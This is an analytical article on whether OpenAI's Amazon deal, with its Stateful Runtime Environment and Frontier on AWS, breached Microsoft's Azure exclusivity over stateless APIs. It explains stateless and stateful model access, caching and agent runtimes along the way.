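Microsoft kept its exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products, and its share of OpenAI's revenue stayed the same. The companies said this share had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so Microsoft would profit from OpenAI's work with Amazon even if Amazon supplied the computers. VentureBeat concluded that this made Microsoft the "ultimate beneficiary" of OpenAI's commercial success, whichever cloud OpenAI used. That seems too strong, because a share of OpenAI's revenue would not replace what Microsoft would earn by also hosting the service and keeping the customer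 on Azure.

The companies then set out the rules on APIs and on Frontier. Near the end, they confirmed that OpenAI had the "flexibility to commit to additional compute elsewhere", and gave Stargate as an example. OpenAI's $100 billion order from AWS was plainly such a commitment, so Microsoft could object only to particular uses of the computers.

### From "API products" to "stateless APIs"

The October terms, as OpenAI published them, did not distinguish between APIs that stored information between requests and APIs that did not.

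In February, the companies wrote instead that Azure was the exclusive cloud provider of *stateless* APIs, using that word three times in one paragraph. Altman made the same distinction in a post that day, which VentureBeat quoted: "Our stateless API will remain exclusive to Azure".

In February, the companies also changed the rule to cover individual calls to a model, instead of classifying whole products as API or non-API as they had in October. Any stateless API calls resulting from a collaboration with a third party, "including Amazon", would go to Azure. Under this wording, AWS might host a product while Azure answered some of the requests it generated.

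| Type of product | October 2025 terms | February 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless API from OpenAI alone | Azure only | Azure only |
| Stateless API developed with Amazon | Azure only | Azure only |
| Stateful API developed with Amazon | Azure only, if it counts as an API product | Not mentioned |
| Non-API product developed with Amazon | Any cloud | Not mentioned, except that stateless calls go to Azure |
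| OpenAI's first-party products | Possibly any cloud, if they are not APIs | "Will continue to be hosted on Azure" |

The difference mattered most for a stateful API developed with Amazon. An API can be stateful; GeekWire, for instance, explained the February statement by contrasting stateless APIs with "stateful APIs" that keep context from one interaction to the next. Under the October wording, Microsoft could have argued that the term "API" included stateful ones. The February wording made that argument harder, because in it the companies described Microsoft's exclusive right without mentioning stateful APIs.

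One explanation is that the contract had always limited Microsoft's right to stateless APIs and the October summary omitted this limit. The companies' use of the word "remains" and their insistence that nothing had changed both fit this explanation. But Microsoft had also described its right without the word "stateless" in January 2025, when it announced that the OpenAI API was exclusive to Azure. It would be a little odd to omit such an important limit twice.

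It is also possible that Microsoft had a broader right and the statement covered only part of it. Confirming a right over stateless APIs does not necessarily mean giving up a right over stateful ones. Microsoft could have argued this in court from the full contract, but it would then have had to explain why it approved such a narrow public description.

OpenAI announced the *Stateful* Runtime Environment on the same day that it and Microsoft began publicly describing the exclusivity as covering *stateless* APIs. The timing suggests that the companies chose the word "stateless" with the Amazon deal in mind. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* observed that the distinction served a legal purpose as well as a technical one. It also stated as fact that a runtime environment fell outside Microsoft's right, which Microsoft's executives came to doubt. The article disclosed that Andrew Ng, who founded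 the newsletter's publisher, sits on Amazon's board.

Microsoft may have accepted the word because it expected to lose very little. An agent in a stateful system still has to send requests to a model, and Microsoft may have assumed that those requests counted as stateless API calls, which would run on Azure. OpenAI may have thought that requests made inside the SRE were part of a stateful product and so did not count as stateless calls. If so, both companies could have sincerely approved the same sentence while expecting the requests to run on different clouds. No published evidence confirms this, but it would explain how they went from a friendly joint statement to talk of a lawsuit in under three weeks.

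### "Always contemplated"

The sentence most awkward for Microsoft was in the paragraph on intellectual property. The companies wrote that collaborations "like the partnership between OpenAI and Amazon were always contemplated" under their agreements, and that Microsoft was "excited to see what they build together".

"Always" cannot be literally true of everything in the Amazon deal because, as GeekWire noted, OpenAI could not develop products jointly with third parties before the October agreement. The companies may have meant only that the October agreement had allowed such partnerships from the start. GeekWire suggested that the earlier restriction and Microsoft's right of first refusal were probably one reason Amazon and OpenAI had not made a deal sooner. The two had signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, so they had apparently been interested in working together for almost three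 years.

"Contemplated" is also weaker than "permitted". The October terms contemplated joint products in that they set rules for them, so Microsoft could welcome a partnership in general and still object if part of it broke a rule. Similarly, the phrase "collaborations like" refers to a type of partnership and is not approval of every term of this one.

The sentence comes immediately after the confirmation that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, so the companies probably meant to reassure readers that Amazon's use of OpenAI's technology did not infringe that licence. They dealt with hosting separately, two paragraphs later.

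Microsoft publicly welcomed the Amazon partnership on the day it was announced. Unless OpenAI and Amazon had withheld important details, Microsoft would have struggled to argue later that joint work with Amazon was objectionable in itself. Its remaining argument was about where particular services ran. The companies have not said how much of the joint collaboration agreement Microsoft had seen by that day.

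### Who would sell Frontier, and who would run it

The two February announcements appear to assign Frontier to different clouds. OpenAI and Amazon named AWS the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for Frontier. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that "OpenAI's first party products, including Frontier, will continue to be hosted on Azure".

A first-party product is one that OpenAI itself makes and sells, such as ChatGPT or Frontier. Hosting a product means running it on one's own computers, and distributing it means selling it to customers. One company often does both, but different companies can do each. For example, an airline could order Frontier from AWS and pay for it on its AWS bill while Microsoft's data centres ran the agents.

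AWS's role was "exclusive" only among "third-party" distributors, so OpenAI could still sell Frontier directly. Google could not distribute it. On an ordinary reading, Microsoft could not either, so Azure would host a product that Microsoft was not allowed to sell. The companies did not explain how this fitted with Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's products.

Reporters found different ways to make the announcements consistent:

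| Interpretation | Work for customers who buy through AWS | Work for customers who buy from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AWS only sells Frontier (GeekWire) | Azure | Azure |
| The models run where the customer buys (Axios, InfoQ) | Models run on Bedrock | Azure |
| The whole product runs where the customer buys (VentureBeat) | Everything runs on AWS | Azure |

The simplest interpretation is GeekWire's, that AWS would take orders for Frontier, "but the product itself remains hosted on Microsoft's infrastructure". If that is right, both announcements were true in their most natural sense, and Microsoft had little reason to complain about Frontier.

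That reading is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it expected Trainium chips, which are in Amazon's data centres, to support demand for Frontier. If Azure did all the work for every customer, Frontier would create no demand for Trainium. The announcement also lists Frontier next to the SRE, which would certainly run on AWS. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was speaking loosely, or that it meant to use Trainium for training the models behind Frontier.

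Axios gave a different account, in which Bedrock would handle inference (the work a model does to produce an answer) for companies that bought Frontier from Amazon, and Azure would handle it for those that bought from OpenAI. Axios had first reported that Microsoft would serve both groups, then published a correction. The change probably reflected new information, perhaps from one of the companies, although Axios did not identify a source. InfoQ and *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* later described the same split, but they add little support because they may have relied on Axios.

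VentureBeat wrote that the Frontier application would stay on Azure, but also that "the entire application" would run on AWS for customers who bought through AWS. Both statements can be true only if each cloud was to have its own copy of Frontier. On 9 March, VentureBeat corrected errors in its article about where customers could get Frontier's stateful runtime, which suggests that even specialist reporters found the arrangement confusing.

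The Axios account does not make clear whether there would be a second copy. OpenAI could keep Frontier's tools for managing agents on Azure while Bedrock ran the models for AWS customers. It would then be accurate to say that Azure hosted Frontier, if "Frontier" meant the application and not the models it uses.

The joint statement does not necessarily rule out running part of Frontier on AWS, although it seems to at first. The companies wrote that first-party products "will continue to be hosted on Azure", but they did not call Azure the "exclusive" host, although they had used that word for stateless APIs in the previous paragraph. ChatGPT is also a first-party product, and OpenAI had announced in November that AWS computers would help power its responses. Unless OpenAI intended to reverse that plan, the statement cannot have meant that every part of every first-party product would run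 only on Azure.

The evidence therefore favours some form of split, with Bedrock running the models for customers who bought Frontier through AWS. A split would also better explain the *Financial Times* story, in which Microsoft objected to the plan for Frontier and not just to the SRE. If Azure had been going to run all of Frontier, Amazon and OpenAI would not have needed a technical system to get around the Azure clause. But with the models on Bedrock, every agent an AWS customer ran on Frontier would send its requests to Amazon's computers, and OpenAI would have to explain why those requests were not stateless API calls.

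## Stateless and stateful access to a model

In their February joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Microsoft's exclusive right covered "stateless" APIs. Software engineers call a system stateless if it handles each request using only what the request contains, and stateful if it also uses information it stored earlier. A web page that converts miles to kilometres is stateless because it needs only the number the visitor types in, while an online shop is stateful because it keeps a record of what is in the basket. AI agents are harder to classify because they combine a stateless model with software that stores a great deal of information.

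### What happens in one request

When an insurer's program asks a model to summarise a claim letter, it sends the letter and an instruction to the API as text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's description of the company's coding agent, explains what happens next. The server arranges the text into a prompt, adding its own instructions and a description of any tools the model can use. It then converts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words represented by whole numbers. The model processes the whole sequence and produces new tokens one at a time, which the server converts back into text and returns as the summary.

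Answering the request does not change the model's weights, so the server could delete both the letter and the summary, and the model would handle the next letter equally well. But if the insurer's next request is only "When did the accident happen?", the model cannot answer, because that request does not include the letter.

Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because software sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new request. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes each request to generate text as "independent and stateless" and explains how to build a conversation by including the previous messages in the next request. The conversation can grow until it fills the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens that one request can use, including the answer.

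A stateless request has to include whatever the model needs, because the server does not supply anything from earlier requests. It can include the user's name, the purpose and a year of correspondence. Some press descriptions of the distinction between stateless and stateful access were therefore misleading. Axios, for example, wrote that in traditional API calls developers query OpenAI's services "without sharing who is asking or for what purpose".

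### Where the history can be stored

Since the model keeps nothing, other software has to store the history. Developers usually put it in one of three places.

The simplest place to keep the conversation history is the customer's own software. Developers who use Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's APIs, must manage the conversation themselves, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*. Codex also works this way, although it uses a newer API that could store the conversation for it. The Codex program on the programmer's computer sends the whole history with each request, which Bolin says keeps its requests "fully stateless" and suits customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. The history includes the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's computer stores and sends back but cannot read.

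The provider can also store the history itself. OpenAI's Responses API saves each response for 30 days by default and gives it an ID. The customer can send that ID with the next question instead of repeating the conversation. OpenAI also offers a "conversation" that holds messages, tool calls and tool results with no 30-day limit.

Finally, a runtime, also called a harness, can store the history. This is the software that operates an agent by calling the model, running the tools and keeping track of the task. It can also store information from outside any conversation, such as half-finished files, the next step in a process, whom the agent is working for and which records it may open. Permissions are safer in a runtime than in a prompt. If an agent has no right to read payroll records, the runtime can refuse the query whatever text the model produces.

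### Three questions about one document

An example shows what stored history changes. An employee asks a model three questions about a 2,000-token report. Each question is 100 tokens long, and each answer is 300 tokens long.

| Question | Customer sends, no stored history | Customer sends, with stored history | Model works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,100 tokens | 2,100 tokens | 2,100 tokens |
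| Second | 2,500 tokens | 100 tokens | 2,500 tokens |
| Third | 2,900 tokens | 100 tokens | 2,900 tokens |
| Total | 7,500 tokens | 2,300 tokens | 7,500 tokens |

Without stored history, the second request must contain the report, the first question, the first answer and the new question. The third request adds the second answer and a third question. With stored history, the customer sends the report once and then only the new questions (plus a short identification number, which the table ignores).

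After twenty questions of the same size, the customer would have sent 118,000 tokens in total without stored history and 4,000 with it.

The last column is the same in both cases. When the customer sends only 100 tokens for the third question, the server retrieves the other 2,800 and gives the model all 2,900. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input, even if the customer uses the identification number. Stored history therefore saves the customer some data traffic and record-keeping, but it does not reduce the number of tokens the model processes.

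Very long tasks are a partial exception. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the model works from less text. This step is called compaction. Developers can also use it with stateless requests, so it does not depend on where they store the history.

### What caching saves

Providers can avoid some of the repeated work by caching. As a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. OpenAI can save those results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. In the example, the model would not have to recalculate the results for the report when it answers the second and third questions.

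At OpenAI's current prices for GPT-5.6 and most later models, writing a token to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price. The first request would cost as much as 2,625 ordinary input tokens, the second 710 and the third 750. The total is 4,085 instead of 7,500, a saving of about 45% on input if the server finds the saved results each time.

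The server may not find the saved results, because they are on particular machines and can expire after half an hour. Any change near the start of the prompt also makes them useless. Bolin recalls a bug in Codex that listed some tools in an inconsistent order, so the prompts no longer matched. Even when caching works, the model must still process the new question and produce the answer, and the old text still takes up room in the context window. A customer without stored history must still send all 7,500 tokens, because the server needs the text to find a match.

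An API with caching can still count as stateless, even though the server may keep something after a request and OpenAI describes the saved results as "application state". According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, the only effects on the response are lower cost and less delay. If the cache disappeared, the model would work from the same input and the customer would pay more. It therefore makes more sense to define statelessness by whether a request depends on stored information than by whether the server stores any.

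### The runtime that OpenAI and Amazon announced

OpenAI argued for the Stateful Runtime Environment (SRE) by pointing to the work that stateless APIs leave to developers. Many prototype agents need only "one prompt, one answer, maybe one tool call", as OpenAI put it in February. An agent handling a company's invoices may need dozens of steps, several databases and a manager's approval. With a stateless API, the company's developers have to decide how to store the agent's progress, run its tools, deal with errors and resume a task after an interruption.

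The SRE was supposed to do this for them. OpenAI promised that agents would have a "working context" made up of four things:

- memory and history
- the state of tools and of the workflow
- the agent's use of its computing environment
- the limits set by its identity and permissions

OpenAI suggested using it for customer support across several systems, sales operations, internal IT and financial processes that need approvals and audits.

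Amazon announced that the SRE would work with Bedrock AgentCore, its existing set of components for building agents. Garman, the head of AWS, told the technology newsletter Stratechery in April that these components included a memory, a safe place to run code and a system of permissions. Jassy explained in a television interview quoted by Amazon that developers do not want to "start from scratch every time" they use a model.

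Software around the model could store all the state in these descriptions. Neither company announced a model that would itself retain information from earlier requests.

### One task, step by step

OpenAI and Amazon did not publish a worked example, so this one is invented, based on the features they announced and how agents ordinarily work. A shopper complains to a retailer about being charged twice for a $900 order.

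| Step | What happens | Model call? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The runtime opens a session and loads the agent's identity, its permissions and any notes about the shopper | No |
| 2 | The runtime sends the complaint, the notes and a list of tools to the model, which returns an instruction to search the payment records | **Yes** |
| 3 | The runtime checks that the agent may read those records, runs the search and stores the result | No |
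| 4 | The runtime sends the model the history and the search result, and the model returns an instruction to refund $900 | **Yes** |
| 5 | The refund exceeds the agent's limit, so the runtime saves the task and waits for a manager | No |
| 6 | The manager approves the next morning, and the runtime restores the task and makes the refund | No |
| 7 | The runtime sends the model the history and confirmation of the refund, and the model writes a reply to the shopper | **Yes** |
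| 8 | The runtime sends the reply, records what the agent did and updates its notes | No |

The runtime's stored state matters most overnight, between steps 5 and 6. The model isn't working on the task then and holds no information about it. The next morning, a different machine could run the model with equally good results, because the runtime supplies the history again.

The runtime would need all three model calls no matter how much it stored. It can retrieve the payment records, but it needs the model to identify the duplicate charge in them. A longer task needs many more model calls. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, and in the basic design the software calls the model again after the tools return their results.

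If the runtime sends the full history with each of these calls, the calls are stateless in the engineering sense. The model receives the same kind of input as it would from a program the retailer wrote itself. The retailer is therefore using a stateful system that makes stateless calls.

OpenAI later documented a service of its own that divides the work in the same way. According to *Architecture*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted agents, the harness "runs the model and tool loop and maintains the agent's session", while a separate environment runs commands and holds files. This makes the sequence above a reasonable guess, though the SRE may have had a different design.

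### What the companies did not disclose

The February announcements left out the most important detail for Microsoft, which was where the model calls would go. There were two obvious possibilities.

It was technically possible for the runtime to run on AWS and send its calls to a model on Azure. Some AWS customers were already doing this. Garman told Stratechery that they had built agents with AgentCore and called OpenAI's models from outside Bedrock. Bickley, the analyst quoted by Network World, pointed out that if Frontier worked this way, Microsoft would be paid for the use of the model.

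The alternative was to run both the runtime and the model on AWS. OpenAI's promise that the SRE "runs natively in Amazon Bedrock" suggests this design, although strictly it describes only the runtime. Garman was clearer in an April interview with Stratechery, saying that the product would use OpenAI's models through Bedrock, partly on Trainium and partly on other chips. The interview took place on the Friday before Microsoft and OpenAI announced the end of the exclusivity, so the plan to run the models on AWS predated the announcement. But the two companies may already have been close to an agreement by then, and the plan could have changed since February.

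In the same interview, Altman agreed that direct access to the API on Azure was distinct from the managed service on Amazon. This distinguishes the two products but does not explain how the managed service communicates with the model.

OpenAI and Amazon have not published that part of the February design. The runtime might have sent the complete text at every step, or it might have kept some of the model's intermediate results between steps. They also did not say whether customers could write the exact prompt that reached the model. If customers could, and the model ran on Bedrock, the SRE would have given them something very close to an ordinary API on AWS.

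The companies also did not specify what information the runtime would store, or in what format. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* noted that these details could affect the cost to a customer of moving to another cloud. Amazon said that the new environments would be "trained to run optimally on AWS's infrastructure", but did not explain what the training involved. The Information reported the following week that the description had confused potential customers.

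### APIs that already store conversations

The February wording is hard to reconcile with the APIs that OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI recommends the Responses API over Chat Completions "because it's stateful". Five months before the October agreement, Microsoft announced in *Introducing New Tools and Features in the Responses API* (2025) that it offered the Responses API on Azure too. Its documentation from about that time, *Azure OpenAI Responses API (Preview)*, described it as "a new stateful API from Azure OpenAI".

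When Microsoft agreed to describe its right as covering stateless APIs, it was selling an OpenAI API that it called stateful. Read literally, the description omits that API, which is the one OpenAI recommends to developers. The companies may have used "stateless" loosely to mean all direct access to a model, but then the word would cover a product that both advertised as stateful.

The Responses API also supports both stateless and stateful use. A developer can turn off storage and send the full history with each request, much as Codex does. Because use can vary between customers, and between requests from the same customer, an engineer can classify individual requests but not the API as a whole.

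VentureBeat advised companies to choose Azure if their AI only needed to "think" and AWS if it needed to "remember and act". Codex is a counterexample because it edits files and runs commands over long sessions using stateless requests.

An API on Amazon's Bedrock could already do some of the work that Amazon and OpenAI were about to present as the job of a new runtime. Bedrock began to support the Responses API in December 2025, including "stateful conversation management" (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Responses API from OpenAI*, 2025). The following month, Bedrock became able to run tools itself during an API request, for example to search the web, execute code or update a database within the customer's AWS account (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side custom tools using the Responses API*, 2026). Bedrock did not yet have OpenAI's leading models, so this did not give customers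 a way around Azure.

In September 2026, OpenAI released the Agents API, a service that runs the Codex harness, stores the agent's session and can provide a computer for the agent to use. Developers can start an agent with a single request (OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, 2026), so the service is evidently both a stateful runtime and an API.

### A customer who clears the state

Suppose the insurer signs up for a stateful runtime but uses it only to summarise claim letters. Its program opens a new session for each letter, gives the agent no tools, collects the summary and deletes the session. Nothing carries over from one letter to the next, so the insurer is using the stateful runtime as a stateless API.

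The provider could discourage this, for example by charging for each new session, but would find it hard to prevent. Every session starts without a history, so the first request in a long project may look the same as the only request in a short one.

Whether this counts as stateless access depends on whether the term is defined by what the system can do or by how the customer uses it. A definition based on capability is easier to apply, because the provider knows in advance what it has built. It is also easy to exploit, since a provider could add optional storage to a stateless API and call the result stateful. A definition based on use avoids that problem, but the provider couldn't classify the access until it saw whether the customer relied on the stored information.

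### A thin memory layer

Adding basic storage takes little work. *Multi-Turn Conversations*, a guide from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes how the company's server does it. The customer sends a new message with the number of the previous response. The server follows the chain of responses backwards, puts the conversation in order, adds the new message and sends everything to the model. If a user writes "My name is Alice" and then asks "What is my name?", the model receives both messages together.

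A programmer could make an API stateful for the customer with a database and a short program, and the model would still receive the same text as before. If that changed the API's category, the category would depend on a minor piece of software that almost anyone could add.

The SRE was meant to do more than keep a conversation log. It would also restore interrupted tasks, control access to a company's databases and keep a record for auditors, which are difficult engineering problems that a log does not solve. But Garman told Stratechery that customers could do "a bunch of these things" with OpenAI's APIs and AWS as separate services. The joint product would make them much easier.

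In the same interview, Altman made the stronger claim that some things could not be made to work reliably at all without the joint product. He also said he no longer saw the harness and the model as "entirely separable". OpenAI adapts the two to each other during the later stages of training, so a model may well perform worse in someone else's harness. Altman was promoting the product, but this is the best technical reason to regard a runtime as more than an API with storage attached. Training a model for a particular harness does not remove the model calls, however, because the model still receives and returns tokens at each step.

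### How sharp the line is

The distinction between stateless and stateful access is quite clear for a single connection between two pieces of software. Engineers can test it by deleting everything the receiving system has kept from earlier requests and sending the same request again. If the model still gets all the information it needs, the request was stateless. A Codex request would pass this test because it contains the whole history, but a request that refers to a stored response by number would fail.

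A runtime has at least two such connections, and one can be stateful while the other is stateless. When the retailer's manager approves the $900 refund, the runtime can act on the approval only if it has kept the task, so the connection between the retailer and the runtime is stateful. The connection between the runtime and the model is stateless if the runtime sends the full history with each call. Microsoft and OpenAI referred to "stateless API calls" in their joint statement but did not say which connection they meant, or whether the term covers calls that only the runtime can make.

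## Would the AWS arrangement have breached the contract?

Microsoft never published its legal argument, but the contract terms that the companies disclosed and the press reports are enough to reconstruct one:

1. Azure has the exclusive right to host API access to OpenAI's models, including access through products that OpenAI makes with other companies.
2. The SRE gives customers this access, and so does Frontier when AWS sells it, because an agent cannot work without calling a model.
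3. Those calls would run on AWS.
4. OpenAI would therefore break its contract with Microsoft.

If the first three claims are true, the conclusion follows, so OpenAI needed to defeat only one of them. According to Carey, lawyers and engineers had spent weeks debating whether Frontier could run on AWS without breaching the API clause. The evidence that the SRE's calls would run on AWS is fairly good, but it is much less clear that those calls would have given customers API access in the contract's sense.

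### How much the exclusive right covered

OpenAI argued that its agreement with Microsoft applied only to "stateless" models, TechSpot reported. Microsoft's statements support this. It agreed to the word "stateless" in the February joint statement, and on 18 March it quoted the sentence containing that word to reporters who asked about the threatened lawsuit. Microsoft had good reason that day to describe its right as broadly as it honestly could, yet it quoted that sentence instead of the October terms, which refer to "Azure API exclusivity" without limiting it to stateless APIs.

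Microsoft could reply that the joint statement was not an amendment and that "stateless" was a loose name for the ordinary API. Its January 2025 announcement did not include the "stateless" limit, but Microsoft would have needed contract language broader than its own latest public summary to win with this argument.

Microsoft may not have needed the broader right. TechSpot reports that Microsoft considered Amazon and OpenAI disingenuous about how they categorised the deal, because nobody could realistically build such a large system without underlying stateless API calls. This argument works even if Microsoft's right covers only stateless calls, because Microsoft could claim that Azure had the exclusive right to host them, including any that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. OpenAI could hardly have disputed that claim, having published almost the same words in February.

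The narrower claim helps Microsoft only if the calls an agent makes inside the SRE count as stateless API calls. An engineer would probably say they do, if the runtime sends the model everything it needs each time. But the contract may use the term differently.

### Whether customers would get API access

ChatGPT calls a model whenever someone sends it a message, but its subscribers are not buying API access. OpenAI could argue that customers of the SRE and Frontier would likewise be paying for working agents rather than API access.

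The October terms support this comparison. They allowed OpenAI to serve "non-API products" on any cloud. Almost everything OpenAI sells calls a model at some point. If an internal model call were enough to make something an API product, OpenAI would have hardly any non-API products and would have gained almost nothing from the permission.

OpenAI also had a precedent. It announced in November 2025 that AWS computers would help power ChatGPT's responses, and there is no sign that Microsoft objected. Microsoft therefore seems to have accepted that a finished product could run some of its model calls on Amazon's machines. The precedent is imperfect because Amazon had no part in making or selling ChatGPT.

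The argument in TechSpot's report is therefore incomplete. The SRE could not work without model calls, but the same is true of ChatGPT. Microsoft also had to show that the SRE's customers would get something that ChatGPT's users do not.

The best candidate is the ability to build other software with the SRE. OpenAI and Amazon offered it to AWS customers who wanted "to build generative AI applications and agents", and developers also use APIs to build applications. Customers would find the SRE on Bedrock, which CIO Dive describes as "an AWS service providing API access to foundation models". If the SRE accepted tasks from other programs, an insurer could use it in place of the API by giving each claim letter to an agent that handled only that letter.

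A sensible test would be how much control customers had over what reached the model, but OpenAI and Amazon did not disclose this. If the runtime generated the prompts and returned only finished work, the SRE would be closer to ChatGPT than to an API.

OpenAI used a different test. According to Turner, its "red line" was a product offered *primarily* as an API. That word would help OpenAI considerably, because a platform could then include an API as a secondary feature. But "primarily" does not appear in the published October terms, so it may come from the full contract or be only OpenAI's interpretation.

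Frontier would probably pass OpenAI's test, since organisations buy it to manage agents and control what they can do. The SRE is a harder case because its main users would be developers. The blogger deathfuel, in *Microsoft's Lawsuit Threat Against OpenAI Is a Bluff*, states as fact that Frontier is a non-API product and so could run on any cloud. That may be right, but it is the point the companies were arguing about.

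According to Particle News, a person familiar with OpenAI's position denied that there was a back door to the stateless models. This denial is about what customers could reach. It would be true even if the models ran entirely on AWS, as long as customers could not send prompts directly to them. Windows Report similarly described the plan as adding memory and context "without directly exposing core models via APIs".

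### The sentence that mentions Amazon

In the February joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Azure would host any stateless API calls "that result from a collaboration between OpenAI and any third party", including Amazon. Both companies could cite this sentence in support of their positions.

Microsoft could point out that the companies published the sentence on the day of the Amazon deal and mentioned Amazon by name. The products in that deal were the SRE, Frontier and the custom models. If the model calls inside all of these are exempt, it is hard to see which calls the companies had in mind. Lawyers generally avoid an interpretation that leaves a sentence with nothing to apply to.

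OpenAI could argue from the rest of the paragraph that "API calls" means calls to an API that customers can buy. Two sentences earlier, the companies wrote that customers could buy "these APIs" from Microsoft or directly from OpenAI. Customers cannot buy the internal connection between a runtime and its model, so on this reading calls over that connection would not be "API calls". The sentence about API calls would still apply if, for example, Amazon and OpenAI built a joint product that used OpenAI's ordinary API.

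OpenAI's interpretation fits the paragraph a little better and preserves the October permission for non-API products. It is much less convincing if the SRE would have let customers send the model whatever they liked, because Amazon would then have been selling a close substitute for the API. However, the joint statement is only a public description, and the contract may define these terms differently.

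### What Amazon told its sales staff

Amazon's instructions to its employees suggest where it thought the legal limit was. Amazon had prepared them before the dispute became public. *Amazon Prepared Internal Talking Points for Sales Teams to Navigate Sensitive Questions* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, described them on 12 March, six days before the *Financial Times* reported Microsoft's threat.

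The instructions went to AWS sales and marketing staff and covered several awkward subjects, including Amazon's relationship with Anthropic and the future of its own Nova models. The accounts of what staff could say about the SRE largely agree:

| Staff could say that the SRE | Staff could not say that the SRE |
|---|---|
| "is powered by" OpenAI models | "enables access to" OpenAI models |
| is "enabled by" them | "calls on" them |
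| "integrates with" them | is a passthrough to GPT |

The ban on "access" closely follows the February joint statement, in which Microsoft and OpenAI described the exclusive right as covering stateless APIs that "provide access to OpenAI's models and IP". On the same day, OpenAI promised AWS customers "access to the Runtime Environment, powered by OpenAI models". In that phrase, customers have access to the runtime, and the models only power it. Amazon was asking its sales staff to make the same distinction.

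The ban on "calls on" is more revealing because the phrase is probably accurate. Amazon may have worried that customers would think they could call the models themselves, or that Microsoft would quote the phrase as an admission that the SRE made API calls.

Neither explanation shows that the SRE broke the contract. The instructions make it likely that Amazon saw customer access as the main legal risk. They would not have protected OpenAI if the product worked differently from its description, since a service that forwarded any prompt to the model would be a passthrough even if no salesperson called it one.

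Shopifreaks reports that Amazon listed the SRE's technical limits as "stay tuned". Those limits might have included whether customers could write their own prompts, the question that mattered most to Microsoft's case, so even the people selling the SRE may not have known the answer.

Carey also reports that Amazon employees could not imply that the models operated outside Azure. That would have been an obvious instruction if the model calls were going to Azure, but Amazon might equally have wanted its staff to avoid the subject because the calls were going elsewhere.

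### Where the model calls would run

OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by sending the SRE's model calls to Azure, the design that the analyst Bickley had raised for Frontier in Network World. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* also stated that Azure would host the stateless calls from the collaboration, though it may only have been repeating the joint statement.

Most of the evidence about the SRE points the other way. The Decoder, summarising The Information's reporting, wrote that the SRE would run OpenAI's models entirely on AWS, without using the versions Microsoft hosted. AWS planned to offer tools for building applications rather than sell the model APIs directly. This account supports Microsoft's position on where the calls would run and OpenAI's position on what customers would buy.

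OpenAI's plan to use Amazon's Trainium chips for the SRE also suggests that the models would run on AWS, because a runtime that only stored files, checked permissions and forwarded requests would have little use for AI chips.

Routing the calls to Azure would also have weakened the promise that the SRE would work inside each customer's own AWS environment. An agent's prompt usually contains the records it is working on. If a bank's agent examined a disputed payment, each model call would have sent details of that payment to Microsoft's data centres. The bank might have accepted this, but it would have had to agree to let a second cloud company handle its data.

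Garman's April remarks to Stratechery about using the models through Bedrock suggest the same thing. Two days after recording the interview, the interviewer heard that Microsoft would announce something the next morning and wondered whether it would be "a preemptive lawsuit". The announcement was the amendment that ended the exclusivity.

The evidence about Frontier is more divided. GeekWire reported that Azure would run it for everyone. If so, no calls would have moved to AWS, and Microsoft's argument fails for Frontier. Axios reported that Bedrock would run the models for AWS customers, in which case the argument could still hold.

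Press reports that Microsoft doubted the plan's "feasibility" do not show where the calls would have run. Running the models on AWS was feasible, since Amazon had the chips and OpenAI could supply the models. According to TechSpot, Microsoft's technical objection was that Amazon and OpenAI could not build the system without stateless calls. This disagreement is mainly about what to call the requests inside a runtime, so the companies would have to agree on a definition before an engineering test could resolve it.

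### What outside analysts thought

Most analysts who commented on the deal thought OpenAI had found a way around Microsoft's right. Bickley told Network World that OpenAI was trying "to exploit a loophole" between stateless and stateful uses of its models. He thought the joint statement implied that stateful models might fall outside Microsoft's exclusive rights, but did not consider the matter settled. He called the agreement "quite convoluted" and suspected that the companies had deliberately left some boundaries unclear.

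Wyatt Mayham of Northwest AI Consulting was more confident. He thought keeping stateless APIs on Azure let OpenAI create a new category of product on AWS, beyond Microsoft's reach. In an article reposted on longform.social, he compared the joint statement to something written by "three law firms simultaneously" and thought the effect was deliberate. In Briefly's *OpenAI launches stateful AI on AWS, signaling a control plane power shift*, he called the arrangement "a clever structural move" that let every company claim a win.

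Georgia Jenkins reached a similar conclusion in an article about the joint statement on The IPKat, an intellectual property law blog. Her article is useful because it appeared on 3 March, two weeks before the threat became public. She understood Microsoft to be the only host for "one-off" requests, while companies such as AWS could develop and deploy more complex, stateful ones. She also thought that Frontier would run on Azure and that customers could reach it through AWS.

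*OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* said the distinction might be "clever legal engineering" that also reflected a real technical change. That change could still involve calls that OpenAI had promised to keep on Azure.

Together, these opinions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the analysts all relied on public documents, mainly the joint statement. Their consensus shows that "stateless" naturally suggests a limit on Microsoft's right, but it cannot show that the full contract contained the same limit.

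Another analyst's comment is more helpful to Microsoft. Sustar, quoted in ITPro's *Why Amazon’s ‘go build it’ AI strategy aligns with OpenAI’s big enterprise*, said that distributing Frontier could give AWS a competitor to Azure OpenAI Services, through which Microsoft sold access to the models. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, seems to have had similar customers in mind when she told staff that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", in a memo quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI leans on AWS Bedrock for the future of business AI adoption*. She wrote that for many of them, that meant Bedrock.

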